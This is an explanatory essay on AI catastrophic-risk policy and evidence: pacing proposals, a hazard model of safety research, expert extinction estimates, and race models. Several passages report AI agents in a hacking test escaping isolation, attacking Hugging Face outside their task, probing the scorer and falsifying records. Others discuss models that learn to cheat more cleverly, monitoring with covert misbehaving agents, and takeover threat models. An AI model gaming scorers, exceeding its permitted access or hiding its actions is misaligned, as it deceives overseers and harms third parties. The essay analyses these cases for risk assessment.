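Anthropic immediately committed to evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release can prevent customers from misusing a model, but it does little about a model that breaks out during training, one of the dangers that worried Amodei.

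He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His estimate depends on safety research producing protections at a reasonable rate.

### How much safety a year can buy

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines that assumption in a mathematical model. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a regulator to keep two promises it might like to make. The first is a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month, and the second is a deadline ensuring that no advance arrives more than a year late, so that a rival has no time to catch up.

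Catastrophe here means permanent loss of control over AI. Its monthly rate, or hazard, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. The term h(F) is the hazard of having a model of that capability in use, which adds up month by month. The term k(F) is the hazard of each further gain in capability, however slowly it comes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. If the total hazard over the whole period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

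The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so safety research must cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. Putting all of a company's computing power into safety would multiply the safety share by 20, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so learning would be only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.

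The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. The task therefore looks possible, but if the productivity of safety research is less than 57 per cent of Gan's main estimate, no policy can fulfil both promises.

Under Gan's preferred policy, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of the total a year earlier takes only an eighth. Most of the rest can go to safety.

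| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Main estimate | 75% | None |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of main estimate | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | Main estimate | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then serve customers as well | Main estimate | 8% | 4.1% |

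A reduction from 75 per cent to 8 per cent seems worth the loss of 13 per cent of services over five years. The comparison understates the benefit, because the 8 per cent figure is based on less productive safety research than the 75 per cent figure. But the five-year figure for lost services understates the difficulty for companies. Under the policy that puts all spare computing power into safety, customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that without public money.

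The results are also only as good as their inputs, which Gan says are judgements and not estimates. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan derives a figure from another AI Futures Project judgement, that having outside assessors limit each company's risk would reduce the 75 per cent to about 40. He treats this as the effect of a year's pause at the start:

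1.386 × e^(−12σ) + 0.018 = 0.511

A total hazard of 1.386 gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a total of 0.511 gives 40 per cent. The hazard during the pause itself is 0.018. Solving for σ gives about 0.086, which means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. This value depends on a guess about the assessors.

Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5 to 10 per cent, much lower than 75 per cent. If the chance at full speed is 10 per cent and the other assumptions stay the same, the hazard has to fall only about 4.4-fold to meet the same ceiling, and a little over six months of full-time safety research could be enough. On the other hand, if safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan's main estimate assumes, his rule for staying under the ceiling delays development by 52 months.

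If safety research achieves nothing, slowing capability research by limiting its share of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. A year's pause at the very start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the early models are fairly harmless and the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. The pause would help less, or even raise the risk, if rapid jumps in capability are especially dangerous.

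Gan's main scenario also contradicts Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. In that scenario, a year's pause at the start, with the freed computing power used for safety research, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 15, and no later pause does better. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and much of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to pause is just over nine months in, but the chance of catastrophe is then 27 per cent, only slightly lower than the 30 per cent for an immediate pause. Researchers could settle part of this disagreement by testing whether safety methods that work on today's models still work on the next ones.

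A monthly ceiling on the hazard can still allow a high total chance of catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. His policies do better because they keep the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who cares about the total chance of catastrophe should set a limit on it.

The model assumes that companies obey and that inspectors can measure the hazard and tell safety research from capability research. It includes a rival only as a fixed deadline and leaves out misuse. It is most useful for showing that the most important unknown is how productive safety research is. Regulators with good evidence that it is productive could promise both safety and a tolerable delay, but without that evidence they can guarantee only one of the two.

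### Fourteen days or ninety

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit, the most specific of these, would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

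It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that postponing its next main training run helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This suggests that extra time can produce useful work, but the figure doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be.

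Häggström (2026), who wants companies to stop, finds a 14-day wait for each generation of models absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that six more generations remain before people lose the ability to stop AI, so the waits would delay disaster by 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he should stop.

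By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei originally wanted. But a company could continue capability research with its older models during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter. Gan studied a harsher rule, under which capability researchers must use a model from many months earlier. Across ten versions of his scenario, the rule did anything from raising the chance of catastrophe by 12 points to lowering it by 36. Pauses that moved computing power into safety research lowered the chance in every version, by 21 to 68 points. The case for a waiting period would therefore be stronger if companies had to use the time for safety work.

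OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want to set limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raise them as safety methods improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first limit would concern whether people can still monitor what models do.

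OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the score is hard to compare between companies and misses some kinds of improvement. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between laboratories, whereas Amodei wants a law.

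### Who writes the conditions

Voluntary conditions are weak because the company they restrain can change them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had a reason, since a pause by one developer may achieve little while others continue. But companies are under the most pressure to cut corners when competitors are close, which is when such a promise lapses.

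Companies can also make their rules stricter, as OpenAI did when it extended monitoring to more of its training in August. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a revision tightens or loosens the rules. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training it postponed, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The article still accepts that a real delay occurred, because the company had already disclosed one in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. This suggests that outsiders could rely more on companies' schedules and conditions if companies had to announce them in documents with legal force.

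Independent evaluators are a better remedy if they have enough access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A regulator setting a speed limit would need this kind of information. But thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy of its own. A company could treat audits the same way, satisfying the wording of a requirement while making its real decisions elsewhere.

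Critics on the other side fear the people who would write or enforce the conditions. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but not about how to restrain the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest laboratories, with their many lawyers, to write rules that keep competitors out. Amodei's proposals would apply to frontier developers, so they would not affect most small companies, but they would affect any that wanted to become frontier developers.

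Conditions can also become a ban that nobody voted for. Under Amodei's plan, public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster will take the blame, but hardly anyone will blame her for medicines that were never developed because she blocked a model. She therefore has a reason to keep asking for more tests.

Legislators could guard against this by making each restriction expire unless they renew it. In Gan's model, however, the danger remaining on a fixed end date depends on how well safety research has gone, so a dangerous system may go ahead on schedule. A restriction that instead lasts until the danger falls to a fixed limit will never end if safety research fails.

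## How strong the evidence is at each level of harm

Anyone who wants to hold back an AI model until the danger is low enough has to estimate the danger. The quality of the evidence varies widely with the harm. Police count cases of AI-assisted fraud, and researchers have tested whether AI helps novices produce a virus. There are no cases of extinction to count, and no experiment can test for it, so people infer its probability from how weaker systems behave and from theories about stronger ones.

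### Fraud and fake sexual images

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its internet crime report for 2025. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI received about a million complaints, of which 22,364, or about 2 per cent, concerned AI. Those complaints involved losses of nearly $893 million, about 4 per cent of the almost $21 billion total.

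The true share is probably higher, because many victims never learn how the fraudster worked. A woman who gets a call in her grandson's voice may not realise that a program cloned it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the FBI's warning that its figures may be too low. The FBI confirmed that AI was used in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion that people lost to investment scams.

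The figures don't measure how much fraud AI has added, though. A criminal who wrote his messages with a chatbot might otherwise have written them himself, so the losses AI added could be well below $893 million even if the FBI missed many cases.

Sexual images that people make without the subject's consent are harder to count, since many victims never find out or don't report them. Surveys avoid some of this problem by asking people directly. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. About 2.2 per cent said they had been victims, and 1.8 per cent admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images. The survey predates many of today's image generators, so it is a poor guide to the present rate. It does show that the harm is real, and researchers can repeat it to see whether new laws or filters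 make a difference.

### Break-ins by AI agents

Evidence about hacking comes from both tests and real events. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks ranked by difficulty. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

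In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. The fullest independent account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI was running a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

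Over about five days, some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. The investigators think the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents also worked on falsifying their records, because they wrongly expected the scorer to read them to check whether they had solved the task honestly. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated had been successfully falsified in some way, always on a small scale.

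The account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates in scope and could remove confidential material. Because there was so much to read, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR did not check its claims. These limits matter for the exact numbers and the agents' motives, but they hardly affect the main finding, since OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks too, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

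AI agents have been observed breaking into real companies without being instructed to, but not causing mass deaths, for example by disabling hospitals or power grids. To do that, they would have to reach such systems, keep them out of action and defeat the people trying to restore them, and the July attack didn't test whether they could do any of these things.

### Novices in a laboratory

Language models do well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people do laboratory work by hand. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without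 the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks with a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 40 per cent after a negative result, assuming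 a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 69 per cent grew cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no effect and a slight hindrance, but makes a tenfold increase very unlikely for these models and these users. The researchers ran this combined analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than a planned analysis.

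The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

Anthropic had released one of the models in the trial, Claude Opus 4, with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5, which participants could use for the last few weeks of the trial. The trial doesn't show that either company was wrong. Both acted because they lacked evidence of safety, and a 2.6-fold increase in the number of people able to make a dangerous virus would be serious.

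The trial is also a weak guide to the worst case. It may understate the risk, because its models are more than a year old and people have had time to get better at using them. But the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would also need a dangerous virus and a way to spread it.

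### Asking experts about catastrophes

Researchers often use surveys to study disasters that nobody has observed or tested. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. If developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

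These results are less alarming than they sound, because the study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The second is only about five times the losses the FBI recorded from internet crime in a single year, and a wave of unemployment could exceed it without killing anyone. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore doesn't mean a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths. If the 18 risks were independent, the estimates would also imply at least an 85 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. The risks surely overlap, but the experts may not have considered the combined probability that their separate answers implied.

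### Why nobody can count AI takeovers

Loss of control over advanced AI has never happened, and the systems that might cause it don't exist yet, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the danger is very high. But in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) concedes that no set of similar cases can show whether the probability is closer to 10 or 50 per cent, so any number is a subjective opinion.

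The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose developers have released 60 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk, this record would rule out a risk above about 5 per cent per release, with 95 per cent confidence, but it couldn't distinguish a 1 per cent risk from none. Equal risk is also implausible, because the safe release of a model too weak to take over anything doesn't show whether a stronger one would.

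Forecasters can't prove their skill at predicting human extinction. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of predictions, and anyone can check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts afterwards. If humanity survives, that single outcome will be only weak evidence that a forecaster who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance was better calibrated than one who gave it 50 per cent.

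### What the published estimates mean

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high answers.

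AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, about half of the respondents gave at least 10 per cent and a quarter gave at least 25 per cent. The researchers answered before the agent incidents of 2026, so the results don't reflect their reactions to those incidents.

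Only about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in that round replied. Nobody knows what the other 90 per cent would have answered, but if their average had been 5 per cent, the mean for everyone would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. People who worry about AI may be more willing to reply, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

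Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked almost the same question before an event on existential risk from AI, gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added a phrase to the question about AI developing unimpeded.

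Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. The two questions are so similar that a 56-year gap suggests many respondents have no settled view. If their timelines are this unstable, their estimates of extinction risk may be too.

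Citing individual experts avoids the low response rates of surveys, but the experts often answer different questions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans. Some people suspected marketing because his post appeared weeks before the company expected to sell shares to the public, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Geoffrey Hinton and others had given similar warnings for years. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at AISI until he moved to an organisation called Resolution, gives a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

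| Source | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than people | Depends on what people do over the next two to ten years |
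| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover, which people might survive | If developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

Irving and Christiano give the same number, but they disagree more than it might appear. Irving estimates the chance that everyone dies, and he doesn't claim precision. He means that several basic debates about AI safety remain open and that he doesn't expect anyone to settle them in time. Christiano estimates the chance that AI systems take power from people if developers follow a path he hopes they'll avoid. If he thought developers were equally likely to follow that path or a more careful one with a 10 per cent risk, his overall estimate would be 30 per cent.

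Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Averaging their estimates of the chance of doom would therefore combine the chances of different outcomes, and the result would not measure the chance of any one of them.

A researcher's estimate of the danger also doesn't show what they want done about it. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent of researchers preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34 per cent preferred slower progress and 29 per cent preferred the current speed. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys may have asked different people different questions, so the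 change could be smaller than it looks.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Yann LeCun's low estimate of the danger rests on his view of the technology. He has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will choose the goals and guardrails of the systems that do. His confidence is therefore also conditional, since the first part of his argument fails if language models, or systems built around them, turn out to be enough.

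The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that what a model can do in a test differs from the power it has in the world. They expect that power to grow slowly, especially in dangerous settings where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators are strict. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

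In their view, stories about a runaway superintelligence usually assume that people will give a system great power before it has proved reliable in less important work. They expect earlier failures to prevent this. They also think people can control AI without perfecting its goals, by using methods familiar from other engineering, such as limiting each program's access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down.

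Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, by which they mean that people don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and might find out through further research. A speculative risk differs from one known to be small, such as the risk from asteroids. They would respond by making society more resilient to many kinds of failure, which would help whether or not the risk is real.

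A simple breakdown shows where they disagree with Irving and Christiano. Suppose an AI takeover requires systems powerful enough to carry it out, goals that lead them to try, and a failure by everyone to stop them. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, arrives at a total of 51 per cent. At 50 per cent for each step, the total is about 12 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is less than 1 per cent. People can therefore reach very different estimates without being certain about any of the steps. The second International AI Safety Report, which had some 100 expert contributors, reached no consensus either. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) quotes the report's finding that some experts consider extinction plausible while others do not.

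The July attack is evidence against one of the three steps, that ordinary controls will be enough, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and they still cooperated and got out. It fits another step, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that failures will show up before anyone gives AI great power, since this one happened in a test. But the agents took control of Hugging Face's systems without being given it. If AI systems can take power for themselves, the argument that people will hand it over slowly is less reassuring.

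### From small incidents to catastrophe

Common harms are poor evidence about rare ones when their causes differ. Before an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the company had relied on its low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. An independent panel later found that this had misled the company, because the precautions that prevent falls don't prevent explosions. The FBI's count of AI-assisted fraud is similarly uninformative about extinction, because it shows that criminals find AI useful but not whether AI systems will stay under control.

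The July attack is more relevant because it involved a failure of control. Christiano argues that current training rewards models for high scores, and that some have learned to cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. In the July attack, agents pursued a score in ways their developer had not authorised, worked together and tried to hide the evidence. According to the introduction to his lectures, Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

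Those are large omissions. An agent trying to pass a test has no obvious reason to overthrow a government, and many of these agents cheated only after they received impossible tasks. At most a few per cent of the agents that OpenAI launched joined the attack. But a few agents were enough to start the collaboration, and a more capable group with the same narrow aim might do far more damage while pursuing it.

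The incident should raise someone's estimate that developers will eventually lose control only to the extent that such an incident is more likely in a world where they do than in one where they don't. Suppose the estimate was 10 per cent beforehand. If the incident is three times as likely in a world where developers lose control, the estimate should rise to 25 per cent. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, because badly designed tests go wrong in both worlds, the estimate should rise to just under 12 per cent. Researchers can't tell which ratio is right without knowing what caused the behaviour.

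Incidents also prompt people to fix things. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators acted on their findings, and OpenAI tightened its security and monitoring after July. If the response halved the danger, someone who had raised their estimate from 10 per cent to 25 should lower it to about 12. People who treat the attack as a bad sign and people who expect it to make AI safer can therefore both be right.

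Correction works only if developers remove the cause and not just the visible behaviour. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Known incidents would then become rarer while the danger grew. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That could be true if the next group of agents hid its activities better, unless investigators learned enough from the July attack to catch it.

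A thorough investigation needs much more than six days of reading. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outsiders would need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. In a deeper study, developers would retrain a model without certain parts of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

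### Observations that would change people's minds

Such a retraining experiment could change minds on both sides. If removing one faulty kind of training task stopped the cheating, and it did not return in more capable models, Christiano and Irving would have good reason to lower their estimates. If the cheating returned in new forms after each repair, Narayanan and Kapoor would have reason to doubt that ordinary engineering can control it.

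A period without incidents would be limited evidence that agents are behaving well, because agents that hide their misbehaviour also leave clean records. Developers can test their monitoring by instructing some agents to misbehave covertly, without telling the monitoring staff which ones. A clean record elsewhere would be reassuring if staff caught nearly all of these agents, but would mean little if they missed half.

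For biology, the most useful evidence would be a larger trial with current models. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate. The case for strict limits on what models may tell novices would be weaker if the trial clearly showed that the models didn't help them. If several times as many people succeeded with AI as without it, it would be much harder to argue that the need for practical skill protects the public.

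The speed of progress matters too, since warnings from weak systems are useful only if people have time to act on them before strong ones arrive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that some programs can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. This doesn't yet demonstrate a general intelligence that keeps accelerating by itself. Repeated large gains with little human help would be a reason to expect less time to correct problems. If the gains soon levelled off, or took years to reach ordinary workplaces, the comparison with electricity would look much stronger.

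## Whether holding back changes the outcome

Evidence of danger gives a developer a reason to hold back only if holding back changes what happens. Developers often say that it wouldn't, because somebody else would build the same thing anyway, perhaps with less care. Physicists used this replaceability argument to justify work on the atomic bomb, and people who build AI use it now.

The argument combines three claims: that the technology is inevitable, that one developer's restraint makes no difference, and that a careful developer should therefore lead. These claims are separate, though people tend to accept or reject them together. The first doesn't imply the second. Death is inevitable, but doctors still affect when it comes. The third claim also fits badly with the second. If a company's departure would change nothing because an equivalent company would replace it, its presence changes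 nothing either. It can do good by leading only if it differs from its rivals, and in that case they can't fully replace it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful company would build a system with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a less careful rival would build one with an 8 per cent risk. If the careful company quits and the rival has an even chance of finishing, the risk is 4 per cent. Quitting is safer if the rival's chance of finishing is below 62.5 per cent. But this assumes that the rival would give up if the careful company finished first. If the rival builds its system regardless, and the first system offers no protection against the second, the careful company raises the total risk from 8 per cent to 12.6 per cent by building its own.

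### What people are bound to invent

The claim that technology is inevitable is usually too vague to examine, but *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) states a precise version. Its technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If governments refuse to fund one route to a capability, people may reach it by another, or general progress in instruments and understanding may eventually make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

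Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that a ban must fail is assuming the conclusion.

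The conjecture also sets no deadline, so it is consistent with superintelligence arriving in five years or after five centuries. The order in which technologies arrive could still affect the outcome, and having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. The conjecture therefore gives a developer no reason to build anything this year, even if it is true.

A decade later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asked what would happen if a future invention were ruinous. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided black balls through luck rather than wise policy.

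Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

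His main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. The US government might ban research in nuclear physics, but banned students would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Others would publish the secret in protest, and foreign scientists would discover it independently. Restraint by a few responsible physicists would cause a short delay at most.

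In another example, he imagines that the Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and might have tested the bomb for that reason. The danger here comes from a few powerful rival governments, so an agreement among them could remove it. The competition to build superintelligence is more like this example, while published AI models that anyone can run are more like the first.

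Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He rejects halting all technological development because he considers it unrealistic and thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper ways of enriching uranium, and notes that a delay can help even if every bad technology eventually arrives. His general remedies are global governance and surveillance thorough enough to stop almost any individual. These are dangerous too, because whoever ran such a system would have enormous power over everyone else.

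### When each developer watches the others

Whether one developer's restraint makes a difference depends on how the others would react. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so choosing less safety helps it win. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

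Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. When e is 0 they don't care who succeeds, and when it is 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Teams cut safety until none could do better by changing its own level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each one chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but they give the following results when μ is 2, which means that capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains from abandoning safety altogether.

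| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger of a race, though extra teams can sometimes reduce it when each knows only its own capability. They also found that teams are safest when they know least about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. This is a problem for proposals to have outsiders measure and publish how capable each company's models are, although the same measurements would let rivals check that a company had slowed down.

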